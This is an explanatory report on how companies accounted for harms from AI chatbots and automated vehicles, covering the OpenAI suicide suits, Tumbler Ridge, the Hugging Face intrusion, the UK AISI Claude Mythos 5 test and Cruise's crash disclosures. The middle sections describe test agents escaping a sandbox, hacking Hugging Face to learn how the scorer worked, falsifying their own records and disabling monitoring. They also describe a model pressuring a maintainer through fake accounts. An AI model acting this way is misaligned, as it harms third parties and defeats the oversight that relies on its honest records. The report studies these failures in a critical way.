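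OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal. This protected the dead boy's privacy but left the public unable to check the company's claim that his parents had quoted him selectively. In December OpenAI said the family wanted to keep only part of the transcripts secret. Edelson's reply to the filing focused on what it left out, saying that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, "have no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life", according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

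No jury has heard the case. In February 2026 a judge joined it with other suits in a single California proceeding, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). He paused the cases until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August. At the start of December, the families were still fighting over whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

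### Character.AI's free-speech defence

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI. When his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, it posted that it was "heartbroken by the tragic loss of one of our users" and listed new safety features. It offered the family condolences but did not admit fault.

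Three months later Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the suit. In such a motion, the defendant argues that the law gives no remedy even if the plaintiff's facts are true. The company relied on the First Amendment, which protects the public's right to receive speech as well as the right to speak. American courts had used similar reasoning to reject suits that blamed suicides on a rock song and a role-playing game.

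In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech. The ruling was narrower than many headlines suggested, because the company could raise the argument again. A song's author means something by it, but it is hard to say whether anyone means something by text that a model generates for one listener. No appeal court reached that question in Garcia's case.

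In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by late November. It told those users that it was "deeply sorry" to remove a key feature. Its 2024 condolences to Garcia had not included an apology for any of the company's own decisions. The ban was also a more substantial remedy than anything in those condolences. Outsiders can check that it exists, but its effect depends on how well the company can detect children who lie about their age.

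In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and families in other states. The court filings did not disclose the terms or include an admission of liability. The settlement spared the families a trial about their children's private lives, but a trial was also the public's best chance to learn what the company had known.

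### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed six people at a school and herself. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported for NPR that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months before the attack for what one lawsuit describes as "gun violence activity and planning". Human reviewers looked at the account, and OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police.

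The public learned from a Wall Street Journal report ten days after the attack that OpenAI staff had argued over whether to alert the authorities. The company then confirmed that staff had considered a referral and decided the conversations did not warrant one, according to CP24 (2026). OpenAI said it had "proactively reached out" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting.

Provincial officials complained that OpenAI did not mention the flagged account when they met the company on 11 February, and asked for an RCMP contact only the next day, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Flagged Tumbler Ridge Suspect in 2025*. Police named the attacker on the day of the meeting, so OpenAI's representatives may not yet have known that she had been a user. It is harder to see why the public had to learn about the account from a newspaper, although a company assisting a murder investigation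 has some reason to keep quiet.

OpenAI gave its fullest explanation on 26 February in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In it, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that reviewers in June 2025 "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account, despite a system meant to catch banned users who return.

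O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence might not mention a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, it would refer the June account to the police. This comes close to admitting that the old threshold was wrong. But O'Leary dated the work on the criteria to "several months ago", so it probably began before the shooting. If the new criteria were in force by then, rechecking old bans against them would have found this account in time to warn the police. The letter doesn't mention any such recheck.

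Many of the hundreds of millions of users write violent fiction, ask about crimes in the news or say things in anger, so a low threshold for referral would send police to the homes of harmless people. No Canadian law required OpenAI to report the account, and its later changes are voluntary, as The Next Web (2026) noted. Readers can't tell whether the June threshold was reasonable without knowing how many accounts OpenAI bans for violence and how many it refers to police.

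Altman apologised in an open letter dated 23 April, a month after promising the premier and the mayor that he would. "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", he wrote in the letter, printed in full by Tumbler RidgeLines (2026). He named the harm and the omission, making this a fuller apology than any OpenAI or Character.AI had offered over a suicide. He did not write that the decision had been wrong, explain how the company had reached it or offer the families anything. His promise to work with "all levels of government" is too vague to check. O'Leary's promise of a direct contact for Canadian police was much easier to check, since the police would know whether they had one. The premier, David Eby, called the apology "grossly insufficient", according to Fortune (2026).

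Days later, seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. According to Insurance Journal (2026), they alleged that the company had kept quiet because a referral would have revealed how much violent conversation ChatGPT handles and put OpenAI's stock market listing at risk. OpenAI replied that it had a zero-tolerance policy on using its tools to assist violence.

Thirty more people who were at the school sued on 2 September. They alleged that OpenAI's investigators had recommended calling the police, and that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, had overruled them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved or that the investigators reported to him. The plaintiffs made this claim "on information and belief", meaning that they do not yet have proof. Kwon's denial is specific enough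 to check against internal emails. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't say whether the investigators recommended calling the police.

OpenAI has asked the federal court to send the cases to Canada. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports the company's argument that the police officers, school officials and mental health workers who could testify are in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a California subpoena. The argument is reasonable because other institutions had also dealt with the attacker. But the records of OpenAI's own decision are in California, and Canadian courts usually award much lower damages. The move would also affect Altman's letter, because British Columbia's Apology Act bars the use of an apology to prove liability, even if it admits fault, while the federal rules of evidence contain no such protection.

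By mid-September OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Eby blamed the new suits on OpenAI, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). On 21 September the province announced its own suit in California. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI had told the police about both accounts, and there are good reasons not to give private messages to a government preparing to sue. But Altman had promised five months earlier to work with that government to prevent another attack, and it could hardly learn much from the case without seeing the messages.

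### The same sentences in new cases

Lawsuits against OpenAI continued through 2026. In June Florida became the first state to sue, and Kristie Carrier, a Canadian, sued over the death of her 24-year-old daughter Alice. Carrier alleges that Alice told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times and that OpenAI's systems never sent the conversations to a human. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports that a man with bipolar disorder sued in July over his own suicide attempt. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports thirteen more complaints on 13 and 14 October, eight of them from state attorneys general.

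OpenAI's replies express sorrow and then describe continuing improvements, often in nearly the same words. In December 2025 the company replied this way to the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself. The heirs say ChatGPT fed his delusions (Fortune (2025)). The table compares that reply with four others.

| Date | Subject | Sorrow | Improvement |
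|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Adam Raine | "deeply saddened" | Developing tools to detect distress better |
| November 2025 | Adam Raine | "deepest sympathies" | Improving training to recognise distress, de-escalate and guide people to support |
| December 2025 | Suzanne Adams | "incredibly heartbreaking" | The same |
| February 2026 | All the coordinated cases | "incredibly heartbreaking" | The same |
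| June 2026 | Alice Carrier | "heartbreaking" | Strengthening responses in sensitive situations |

The February entry comes from OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which repeats word for word the four principles for handling litigation from the November post. OpenAI asked readers there to "reserve judgment" while the facts emerged in court.

A statement general enough to fit every case doesn't explain what happened in any of them, although similar cases may call for similar words, and a company that commented on each dead person's life would rightly be criticised. "Heartbreaking" suggests a misfortune that nobody could have expected. As in Scott and Lyman's point about clumsy people, it becomes less convincing each time the company uses it.

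The one specific point in OpenAI's reply to Carrier was that the version of ChatGPT her daughter had used was no longer available, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). Many of the suits concern GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024. OpenAI itself found it too inclined to flatter and agree, as Cole (2026) recalls in a *Tell Everyone* article about Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old man who died in 2025. Withdrawing a model protects later users, but mentioning the withdrawal after a death implies that the model was part of the problem.

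The October suits by the attorneys general make reassuring statements riskier. The suits mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. The rules that protect condolences do not protect false assurances of safety, and they keep out evidence of a later fix only when a plaintiff uses it to prove earlier fault.

### Causation and the two accounts

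OpenAI has a serious argument about causation. Suicide rarely has one cause, and courts have traditionally treated it, with some exceptions, as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link between a defendant's negligence and the death. With a product this widely used, a death soon after someone used it could also be a coincidence. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users died by suicide at the worldwide rate of about nine per 100,000 a year, some 80,000 would do so every year even if the chatbot had no influence, and many of them would have used it in their last weeks.

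That calculation shows that a conversation before a death proves little by itself, though a particular conversation may still have done harm. The transcripts are much better evidence than most families have, because they record what the chatbot wrote and how the person answered, but they can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. The lawyers for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, try to address this by stressing that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause (Tech Justice Law (2026)). That is one side's summary, and families and doctors often miss warning signs.

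A plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the chatbot was the only cause. In California, it is generally enough that a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor, and a jury can divide responsibility, as the Florida jury did between Tesla and George McGee. A history of suicidal thoughts helps the defence because it makes it more likely that Adam Raine would have been at risk without ChatGPT, but it also helps the plaintiffs because the safeguards existed for people like him.

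OpenAI is entitled to defend itself, and its court filings do more for accountability than its blog posts because a judge and the other side can question them. The families are right that OpenAI's public and legal accounts cannot both be complete, but the two are mostly compatible, since safeguards can weaken in long conversations and a user can also break the rules. In August 2025 OpenAI told the public about the weakened safeguards but not the misuse. In November it told the court about the misuse, while its public post only hinted at it. Readers needed both accounts to understand the company's position. Only the word "unforeseeable" directly contradicts what OpenAI had already published.

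OpenAI could answer some of the family's questions without conceding that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. The company could say whether any employee saw them and when it first learned that its safeguards weaken in long conversations.

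## Published investigations of failures inside AI laboratories

The questions of who saw Adam Raine's flagged messages and when OpenAI learned that its safeguards weaken concern what happened inside the company. Software engineers usually answer such questions in a post-mortem, a technical account of how a failure happened and what has changed. Many firms write post-mortems only for their own staff, but some publish them, especially after an outage that customers noticed.

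These investigations are usually blameless, meaning that the writers assume everyone acted reasonably on what they knew at the time and ask why the wrong action looked right. John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, popularised this approach in 2012. He borrowed it from aviation and medicine, where people who feared punishment had tended to hide details. It protects individual engineers without excusing the organisation, which can still admit that it launched too early. But a company can abuse the approach by leaving out the decision as well as the name of whoever made it.

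In 2025 OpenAI published an early investigation of a chatbot's behaviour. On 25 April it finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and rash plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later and posted a short, vague explanation, followed on 2 May by a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. OpenAI wrote that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. Its standard tests and a trial with some users had given good results. A few expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it described as "the wrong call".

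That account names no employee, but it identifies the decision, the evidence against it and OpenAI's reason for overriding that evidence. Outsiders could not independently verify any of this.

### The first accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given the agents a series of hacking exercises called ExploitGym in an environment it had tried to seal off. It had switched off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to KQED, OpenAI told the models to hack but did not tell them to go outside the test environment.

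Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It blamed an autonomous AI agent and, according to Fortune (2026), did not know who had sent it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On 20 July the two companies compared evidence and found they were probably investigating the same incident.

Regardless of what state law required it to report, OpenAI went public one day later. In the Tumbler Ridge case, by contrast, the public learned about the attacker's account from a newspaper. The title of OpenAI's first post (2026), "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", leaves out who had attacked whom, but OpenAI did name its models in the post itself. It also called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", included a chart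 of how well recent models perform in long hacking tests, and invited security teams to apply for access to its own tools.

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow for its article *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The statement's title and chart support his view, but defenders did need to know what the models could do, and a company seeking only publicity would have been unlikely to risk the subpoena and lawsuit that followed. A fairer criticism is that OpenAI gave many details about the models' abilities and few about its own conduct. It wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not mention that the same team had shut down a compromised part of the test environment on 5 July.

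Hugging Face also drew a lesson that suited its business, which is hosting openly available models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, quoted in OpenAI's post, said the incident proved "a point we've long believed", that AI safety depends on openness and broad access. Four days later, Delangue asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

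Others also asked OpenAI for more details. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who asked for a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, posted 13 points to explore. Fifteen state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI in August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), and Alabama issued a subpoena.

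At the end of July Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem. OpenAI contributed to it but added only seven bullet points to its own post, Fortune reported. Hugging Face, the victim, gave a full account four weeks before OpenAI, the company responsible. Its job was easier because it only had to reconstruct what happened on its own servers, while OpenAI had to explain why its agents had gone there.

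### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI published its full account on 26 August in a 37-page technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both included facts missing from the July post. The table draws on the technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not grasp that the board existed or why it mattered |
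| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to test agents using the board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared software service | OpenAI shut the service down, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in by AI agents | OpenAI asked only about its own data |
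| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own network | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

These are damaging admissions, and OpenAI deserves credit for making them. The entry for 27 June is the worst, because it shows that a monitor worked, staff roughly understood what they were seeing, and the test continued anyway. It also fits poorly with OpenAI's explanation that the message board was not apparent to the leaders in charge on 5 July, eight days later. Someone at the company knew, but the information did not reach those leaders. OpenAI left the June alert out of the blog post, which far more people will have read than the report.

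OpenAI wrote in the post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the report it wrote "could have". Only "should have" is an admission that OpenAI fell short of a duty. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quoted the weaker "could have".

OpenAI's timeline describes the June decision to continue the test in one sentence and does not explain it. The blameless convention did not require OpenAI to name the person on call, but it would be useful to know why continuing seemed sensible to that person. Perhaps nobody on call had the authority to stop a research test, or perhaps agents misbehaved so often that one more case seemed routine. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

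It also described the intrusion as "an outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. None of these conditions was rare on its own. ExploitGym had 198 tasks, 22% of its 898, that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and agents had been leaving one another notes since May. The combination may have been unusual, but OpenAI had been running tests that made it more likely.

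OpenAI's main remedy is to have software read the agents' written reasoning and alert staff to misconduct. It says that its current monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the incident is not a fair test because OpenAI used what it learned from it to improve its monitoring. An alert also achieves nothing if staff let the run continue, so the new rule for responders matters more. In the most severe cases, they should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is much more specific than most corporate promises, though outsiders still can't check whether OpenAI follows it.

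A press article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), also pointed out that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents, and that its report had none of the code or system evidence in Hugging Face's post-mortem. The article criticized the report for leaving out the messages between agents that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference. That is a fair criticism of the technical report, although OpenAI quoted a number of the messages in the blog post.

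### Outside investigators on the company's terms

OpenAI also let in three outsiders, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt from Redwood. Greenblatt had published his list of questions a few days before his first visit. OpenAI probably would not have chosen him if it had wanted an easy review.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). They studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and found that roughly 1,200 agents had used a message board and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

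METR's investigation corrected OpenAI's first account of the motive. In July OpenAI had written that the models broke in to get test solutions and were "hyperfocused" on "a rather narrow testing goal". METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of finding one another. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating, though OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this. METR also found that agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts. Trying to fool the evaluation is more worrying than looking up the answers. In an August post, OpenAI broadly accepted METR's account.

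The terms of the review limited what METR could find out, however. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the report, gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The May incidents and the later break-in to OpenAI's own network were out of scope, as were OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes. The seven questions METR had to answer all concerned the models and the test, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they cooperated and whether they hid anything, and none concerned what OpenAI's staff knew or did. The public has only OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings.

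OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general terms of the engagement. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions had been removed. OpenAI suggested other changes, and METR edited the report's emphasis and tone in response. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It wrote that it had worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this concern had affected its "judgment calls" in drafting, though it stood by its conclusions.

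A more unusual weakness was that the investigators relied on one of the two OpenAI models that had taken part in the attack. There were too many transcripts for people to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to that model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It made mistakes that they caught late, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

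CrowdStrike, the security company that OpenAI cited as an external adviser, had a different role as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel", according to OpenAI's report. Companies often hire investigators this way because it can help them keep the findings confidential in a lawsuit. The precaution is sensible, but it makes CrowdStrike part of OpenAI's legal team in this matter rather than an independent check on OpenAI.

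According to The Decoder, METR has since called for outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the right to run the models involved and analyse the training data. This access would help explain why the models behaved as they did. To learn why people ignored the warnings, investigators would also need to interview the staff on duty and read their messages, as the NTSB does after a crash.

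### "A warning shot"

In its August post, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The company described it as evidence that agents without proper safeguards can now get around technical controls and "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

There is a good case that this was candid. OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. Other companies had similar problems. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Keeping quiet about a danger that competitors shared would have helped nobody. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained in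 July that few people seemed ready to face the implications.

Calling the July incident a warning shot is still too generous to OpenAI. A warning shot is meant to miss, but this incident hit Hugging Face. It was a warning to the public, but according to OpenAI's own timeline, its staff had already seen agents slipping their restrictions in late May and again in June.

The phrase "for the world" can shift responsibility, depending on how the company uses it. In August, OpenAI used it next to a list of its own failings. In November, when California sued, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state appeared "to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab had identified. Every lab may have trouble controlling its agents, but his response is an excuse because the state's complaint is about how OpenAI ran these tests and what it told the public about them.

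### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls OpenAI's public statements "self-serving" and objects to the talk of "rogue" systems. It argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them.

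*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. No court has tested that figure, and it depends heavily on what counts as losing control. Bonta's complaint also simplifies how OpenAI discovered the problem. He writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI reported that its own alert started the inquiry on 19 July, and that it then approached Hugging Face. That version is hardly better for OpenAI, since it had found agents in control of part of its test environment two weeks earlier.

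Much of the state's case comes from OpenAI's own publications. Bonta points to the warning signs before the attack, to an October disclosure that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring, and to a later research report on how capable models become harder to supervise. Companies may conclude that publishing a frank post-mortem helps whoever sues them. Federal law keeps the NTSB's reports out of suits for damages partly for this reason, but a company's own post-mortem has no such protection.

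Still, Bonta could have obtained many of the same facts by subpoena, and if publication had ended the matter, OpenAI would have chosen the investigators, the questions and the consequences. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively. Unlike METR or the press, a judge can compel the production of documents and settle that disagreement. A reasonable compromise would be to reduce penalties for companies that disclose early and fully, as some regulators already do in other fields.

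### Claude Mythos 5 and the UK's test

Also in July 2026, a hacking test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, went wrong. The institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

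Both organisations published analyses in October. Neither could easily deny its part, since Anthropic had trained the model and the institute had given it a way to reach real people. The institute's title, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, acknowledges the incident as the institute's own but attributes the alignment failure (the gap between what the model did and what people wanted) to the model.

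The institute replayed the scenario many times, which let it test whether the model had attacked because it took everything in the test to be make-believe. If so, the fault would lie mostly with whoever set up the test. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, and when asked separately, the model often described attacking as harmful. Confusion about the target therefore doesn't explain much of its behaviour.

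Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, which Anthropic could cite as progress, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested. A model that behaves well because a situation looks like a test may not behave well elsewhere, so the improvement is hard to measure. The institute was right to publish the two results together.

In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Few companies would describe their own product so harshly. But that description is of the model, which cannot be held accountable any more than Air Canada's chatbot could. Anthropic owes the public an explanation of how its training produced such a model and what its checks before release had shown.

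Here too, nobody outside the two organisations chose the investigators. But two parties with different interests examined the same event, and each had a reason to point out what the other had left out. The institute could rerun the test itself instead of relying on records the developer had selected, so its account of the model is easier to trust than OpenAI's account of its own agents. The institute's account of its own decision to leave the internet connected needs as much scrutiny as a company's account of its own conduct. Like METR, the institute also depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models.

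## Incomplete statements and crash-reporting rules for automated vehicles

The UK institute could check Anthropic's account because it had its own evidence. Outsiders without such evidence may never notice what a company has left out. An incomplete statement contains only true sentences but omits a material fact, meaning one that would change what a reasonable reader concludes.

In a 2024 case about disclosures to investors, the US Supreme Court distinguished silence from half-truths by comparing a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who misleads them by saying he had dessert. Every short statement omits something, so a critic who calls one misleading should show that the company knew the missing fact and that the fact was relevant to the subject it chose to discuss.

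### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman crossing a San Francisco street against a red light and knocked her into the path of a driverless car, Local News Matters (2024) reported. The car belonged to Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM). It braked, ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath. It dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

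Cruise told reporters that a human driver had struck the pedestrian and launched her in front of its car, which "braked aggressively to minimize the impact". It added that the car had stayed in place at the request of the police. Each sentence was true, but readers would have wrongly assumed that the car had not moved since hitting her.

Cruise may not have known about the dragging when it drafted those lines. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew, and the company kept using the statement. The IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports that a law firm hired by Cruise later attributed this to a "myopic focus" on correcting reports that its car, rather than the human driver, had caused the collision. Those reports were wrong and Cruise had a fair reason to correct them, but its account left out the dragging, the worst thing its own car had done.

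On 3 October Cruise also briefed public officials.

| Who | What Cruise provided | When they had the full video |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | A video, with no mention of the dragging | Cruise tried to play it on 3 October |
| NHTSA | A video, with no mention of the dragging, then a written report that omitted it | Cruise tried to play it on 3 October |
| California DMV | A video, which the DMV said ended at the car's first stop | 13 October |
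| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides | A phone call that did not mention the dragging | 19 October |

The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise insisted that it had shown the DMV everything.

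Cruise and the officials could both have been telling the truth about the video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel published its findings in January 2024 after interviewing 88 Cruise employees and contractors and reviewing over 200,000 documents. According to Cruise's summary, staff "played, or attempted to play" a 45-second video that included the dragging, but never pointed the dragging out. Fortune (2024) reported that internet trouble kept some officials from seeing that part. If staff had mentioned the dragging aloud, those officials would have known about it anyway.

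Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence to date did not establish an intent to deceive regulators in those briefings. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) overstated the firm's conclusion on intent, reporting it as a finding that staff "didn't intentionally deceive or mislead regulators".

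The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but contained nothing about GM's. The report was still far more candid than most companies' accounts. Cruise did not fully control it, because a judge at the utilities commission had ordered the company to attach it to its settlement papers, as Cruise (2024) acknowledged in a filing.

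In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the crime of providing a false record to NHTSA "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This doesn't strictly contradict Quinn Emanuel's finding about intent, which concerned Cruise's spoken briefings and not its written report. But someone who had read only the January findings would have had a much milder view of what Cruise had done.

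| Body and date | Legal basis | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV, October 2023 | State rules on unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information | Suspension of the driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | Its rule against misleading the commission | $112,500 |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | The federal crash-reporting order | $1.5 million, a corrective plan and at least two years of closer oversight |
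| Justice Department, November 2024 | The federal law against falsifying records to influence an investigation | $500,000 and a deferred prosecution agreement |

Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company keeps to the terms. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise's agreement lasts three years, so it runs until November 2027. The government credited the company for its prompt internal investigation and offer of cooperation, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*.

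The fines total about $2.1 million, a small amount compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. The utilities commission alone could have sought up to $1.5 million, or $100,000 for each of the 15 days it went without the full facts, but it settled for $7,500 a day.

Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. Within days it stopped driverless operations across the country. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff the next month. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing the time and money it would need and the growing competition. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a self-inflicted wound. Prompt disclosure would have given the DMV one less reason for it, but might not have saved the service, since the DMV also considered the cars unsafe.

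Cruise broke federal law because it had a duty to report the crash to NHTSA and its report was incomplete. None of the federal penalties was for its press statement, which left out the same information.

### The Standing General Order

That duty comes from an order NHTSA first issued in June 2021, using its power to require reports from any person. Before then, the agency often learned of such crashes late or from the news. The order now covers 106 companies, including carmakers, suppliers, software developers and fleet operators, but not individual drivers.

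Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report certain crashes on public roads if an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A system also counts as engaged if an attempt to turn it on failed. The company must report an alleged crash without waiting to verify it. A company that fails to report on time, fully and truthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

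The 2025 version, in force since 16 June of that year, relaxed several requirements.

| | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days, update the next month if key facts change |
| Airbag deployment | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Five days, for both kinds of system | Five days, for automated driving systems only |
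| Other crashes of automated driving systems | All of them, monthly | Monthly, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved |
| A month with no new information | A report confirming this | Nothing |

In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA said that the one-day deadline had forced companies to keep staff on call on weekends and holidays, while the agency often took several days to follow up. Companies also tended to phone the agency about the most notable crashes straight away.

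Those are reasonable grounds, and a longer deadline would probably not have changed much in Cruise's case, because the company knew about the dragging within hours but was not candid about it. However, the change means that the public record of a fatal crash can start four days later than before, when the company's press statement may already have shaped the coverage.

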